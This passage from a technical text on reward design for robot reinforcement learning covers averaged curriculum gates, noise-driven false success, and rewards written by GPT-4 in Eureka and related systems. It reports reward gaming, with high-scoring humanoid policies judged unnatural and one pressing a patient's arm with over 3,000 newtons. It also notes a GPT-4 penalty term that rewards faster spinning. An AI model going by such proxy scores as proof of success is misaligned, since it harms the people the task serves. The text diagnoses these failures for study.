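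Separate curves cannot show a quantity that no term measures, such as the twisted waist of Bora's humanoid. They can also hide a large failure in an average. While that robot was being trained to lift a leg, a curriculum gate allowed the reference motion to grow only if the tracking error, averaged over all joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The gate never blocked an increase, and all seven increases happened almost as early as the schedule permitted. Yet this was the failed leg lift described earlier, with the hip 59 degrees (1.03 radians) off target.

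Bora derives a bound that explains how the gate missed this. Suppose one of n joints misses by e* for a fraction ρ of the motion, and every other error is at most ε. The average error is then at most

ρe*/n + ε

A gate that accepts any average below τ therefore accepts every miss with

e* < n(τ − ε)/ρ

The robot had ten tracked joints, and the hip was off target by 1.03 radians for roughly 30% of the motion. This added 0.3 × 1.03/10 ≈ 0.03 radians to the average error. The measured average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, which leaves about 0.035 for all the other errors. With ε = 0.035 and τ = 0.25, a miss of up to 7 radians would pass the gate, which is more than a full turn of the joint.

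A much lower threshold would be a poor fix, because one low enough to detect the hip error, about 0.06 radians, would also refuse a robot that lifts its leg properly with every joint 4 degrees off. Bora recommends gating on the largest error among the joints that the motion uses, and also checking that the lifted foot carries less than 1 newton for part of the swing and reaches a minimum height. Bora also recommends counting refusals, because passing a gate that has never refused anything is no evidence that the robot is ready.

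The new requirements must be achievable. One required the foot to be in the air for 50 per cent of the swing, but when Bora played the reference motion at half size without a policy, the foot was in the air for only about 30 per cent. This check takes one short simulation and shows at least one level that the robot can reach.

### After training: noise, variation and removal

Exploration noise alone can make a policy appear to succeed. In the leg-lift experiment, the foot height recorded during training was 61 to 69 per cent of its target, but when Bora ran the same policy without noise, the foot did not lift at all. Noise at the ankles had tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre while the foot still carried about 360 newtons. Averaging over more episodes would only have measured the effect of the noise more precisely. Bora's remedies are to test without noise and to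 count height only while the foot carries less than 1 newton.

The test itself can have a systematic error. Bora pushed a batch of walking robots sideways, and 88 per cent fell after a push of 0.5 m/s, but only 50 per cent fell after a push of 2 m/s. All the robots had started together, so every push came at the same point in the stride. After Bora randomised the timing, the share that fell, averaged over four directions, rose steadily from 3 per cent for the weakest push to 47 per cent for the strongest.

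The next check is to retrain with each weight and width halved and doubled, and with different random seeds. If a small change ruins the result, the reward may have worked by luck. Learning settings, such as the discount factor and the algorithm, should be varied too. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the hunger-and-thirst task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.07 with the first, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. One reward led to a score of 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm but only 107 with A2C.

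Booth and colleagues call this problem overfitting the reward to the algorithm, and many participants in their study did it without noticing. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. The study tested only one small task, so the correlations may be higher elsewhere. Still, a robot designer who switches from PPO to another method should expect to tune the reward again.

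The last check is to remove the shaping terms and continue training the policy. If success holds, the terms were only guidance, but if it drops, some of them may have been part of the intended objective. For the walking robot, removing the penalty for sliding would again make the reward 79 for vibrating and 69 for walking. The gait would probably get worse, so that penalty belongs in the objective. It is also worthwhile to train once from scratch without shaping, to see whether shaping is needed. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 97 per cent of participants used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain success reward.

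### Rewards written by language models

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates the cycle of writing a reward, training on it and revising it. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and a task description, and writes 16 candidate rewards. PPO trains a policy on each. The best candidate goes back to GPT-4 with a log of how each reward term changed during training, and the cycle runs five times. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks.

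Eureka's prompt to GPT-4 suggests normalising reward terms with functions such as exp, each with its own "temperature", which plays the role of the width. According to the prompt, if a term's value hardly changes throughout training, which is a symptom of saturation, the algorithm can't optimise the term as written. GPT-4 should then consider changing its temperature, rewriting it or dropping it. When Ma and colleagues withheld the record of individual terms' values from GPT-4 on nine of the tasks, the average score fell by 28.6 per cent.

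In a published example, for a robot hand that turns an object, one term is exp(−20x), where x is the rotation error. GPT-4 later changes the 20 to 30. This "temperature" multiplies the error, so raising it narrows the kernel, from a width of 0.05 to 0.033. GPT-4 also adds a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5, which is

0.2 · exp(−5 · (speed − 0.5))

The penalty is 0.2 just above the limit but 0.0013 at a speed of 1.5, so spinning the object faster once it exceeds the limit reduces the penalty. This is presumably the opposite of what the term was for. Computing the slope at two speeds would have revealed the mistake.

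Eureka also needs a success measure to pick the best candidate, and its feedback still relies on metrics that a person has to define (*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, 2025). For the running humanoid, the measure was the distance covered. When Ma and colleagues used written feedback from a person instead, the humanoid ran a little slower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred its gait.

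Later systems vary what feedback the language model gets. Wang and colleagues ran a short trial, then told the model what was probably wrong with the reward. On the key-and-door puzzle, success rose from 58.3 per cent with a single attempt to 97.6 per cent with up to three revisions. Much of the gain came from including a fixed list of common mistakes in the prompt. With that list and the raw results but no diagnosis, success was 87.6 per cent, and with ten runs each, the difference between 87.6 and 97.6 per cent could be chance. They also compared single attempts with revisions using the same list, on three language models and two puzzles, and none of the six differences was statistically clear.

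The timing of the test affects which candidate reward looks best. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHyVE*, copied a partly trained policy, trained each copy briefly on a different reward and compared the results. While the policy was still weak, the ranking of the rewards was unreliable. A reward that is useful late in training can be too sharp for a weak policy, as a narrow kernel would be. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, starting with a dense reward and switching early to one closer to the task raised the peak success score from 0.215 to 0.389, averaged over eight runs. By the end of training, these scores had fallen to 0.022 and 0.163, so the peak alone would have greatly overstated final performance.

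*RDA* (2026) doesn't need a human-defined score. A vision-language model splits the task into parts, writes a reward term for each and judges the trained policy from pictures. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared *RDA* with five other systems and found it less consistent on HumanoidBench and on tasks in which a robot assists a patient, probably because pictures don't show everything that matters. When two of the researchers rated videos for task completion, their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 for simple arm tasks, but only 0.26 on HumanoidBench. Speed and contact force are hard to see, so the paper recommends giving the model measurements as well.

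The same paper tested 30 design choices, including how to summarise feedback and how to pick candidates, and only four clearly helped. High scores also did not reliably indicate good behaviour. Of 67 trained humanoid policies, nine scored above 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. One high-scoring policy, trained to scratch a patient's itch, at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.
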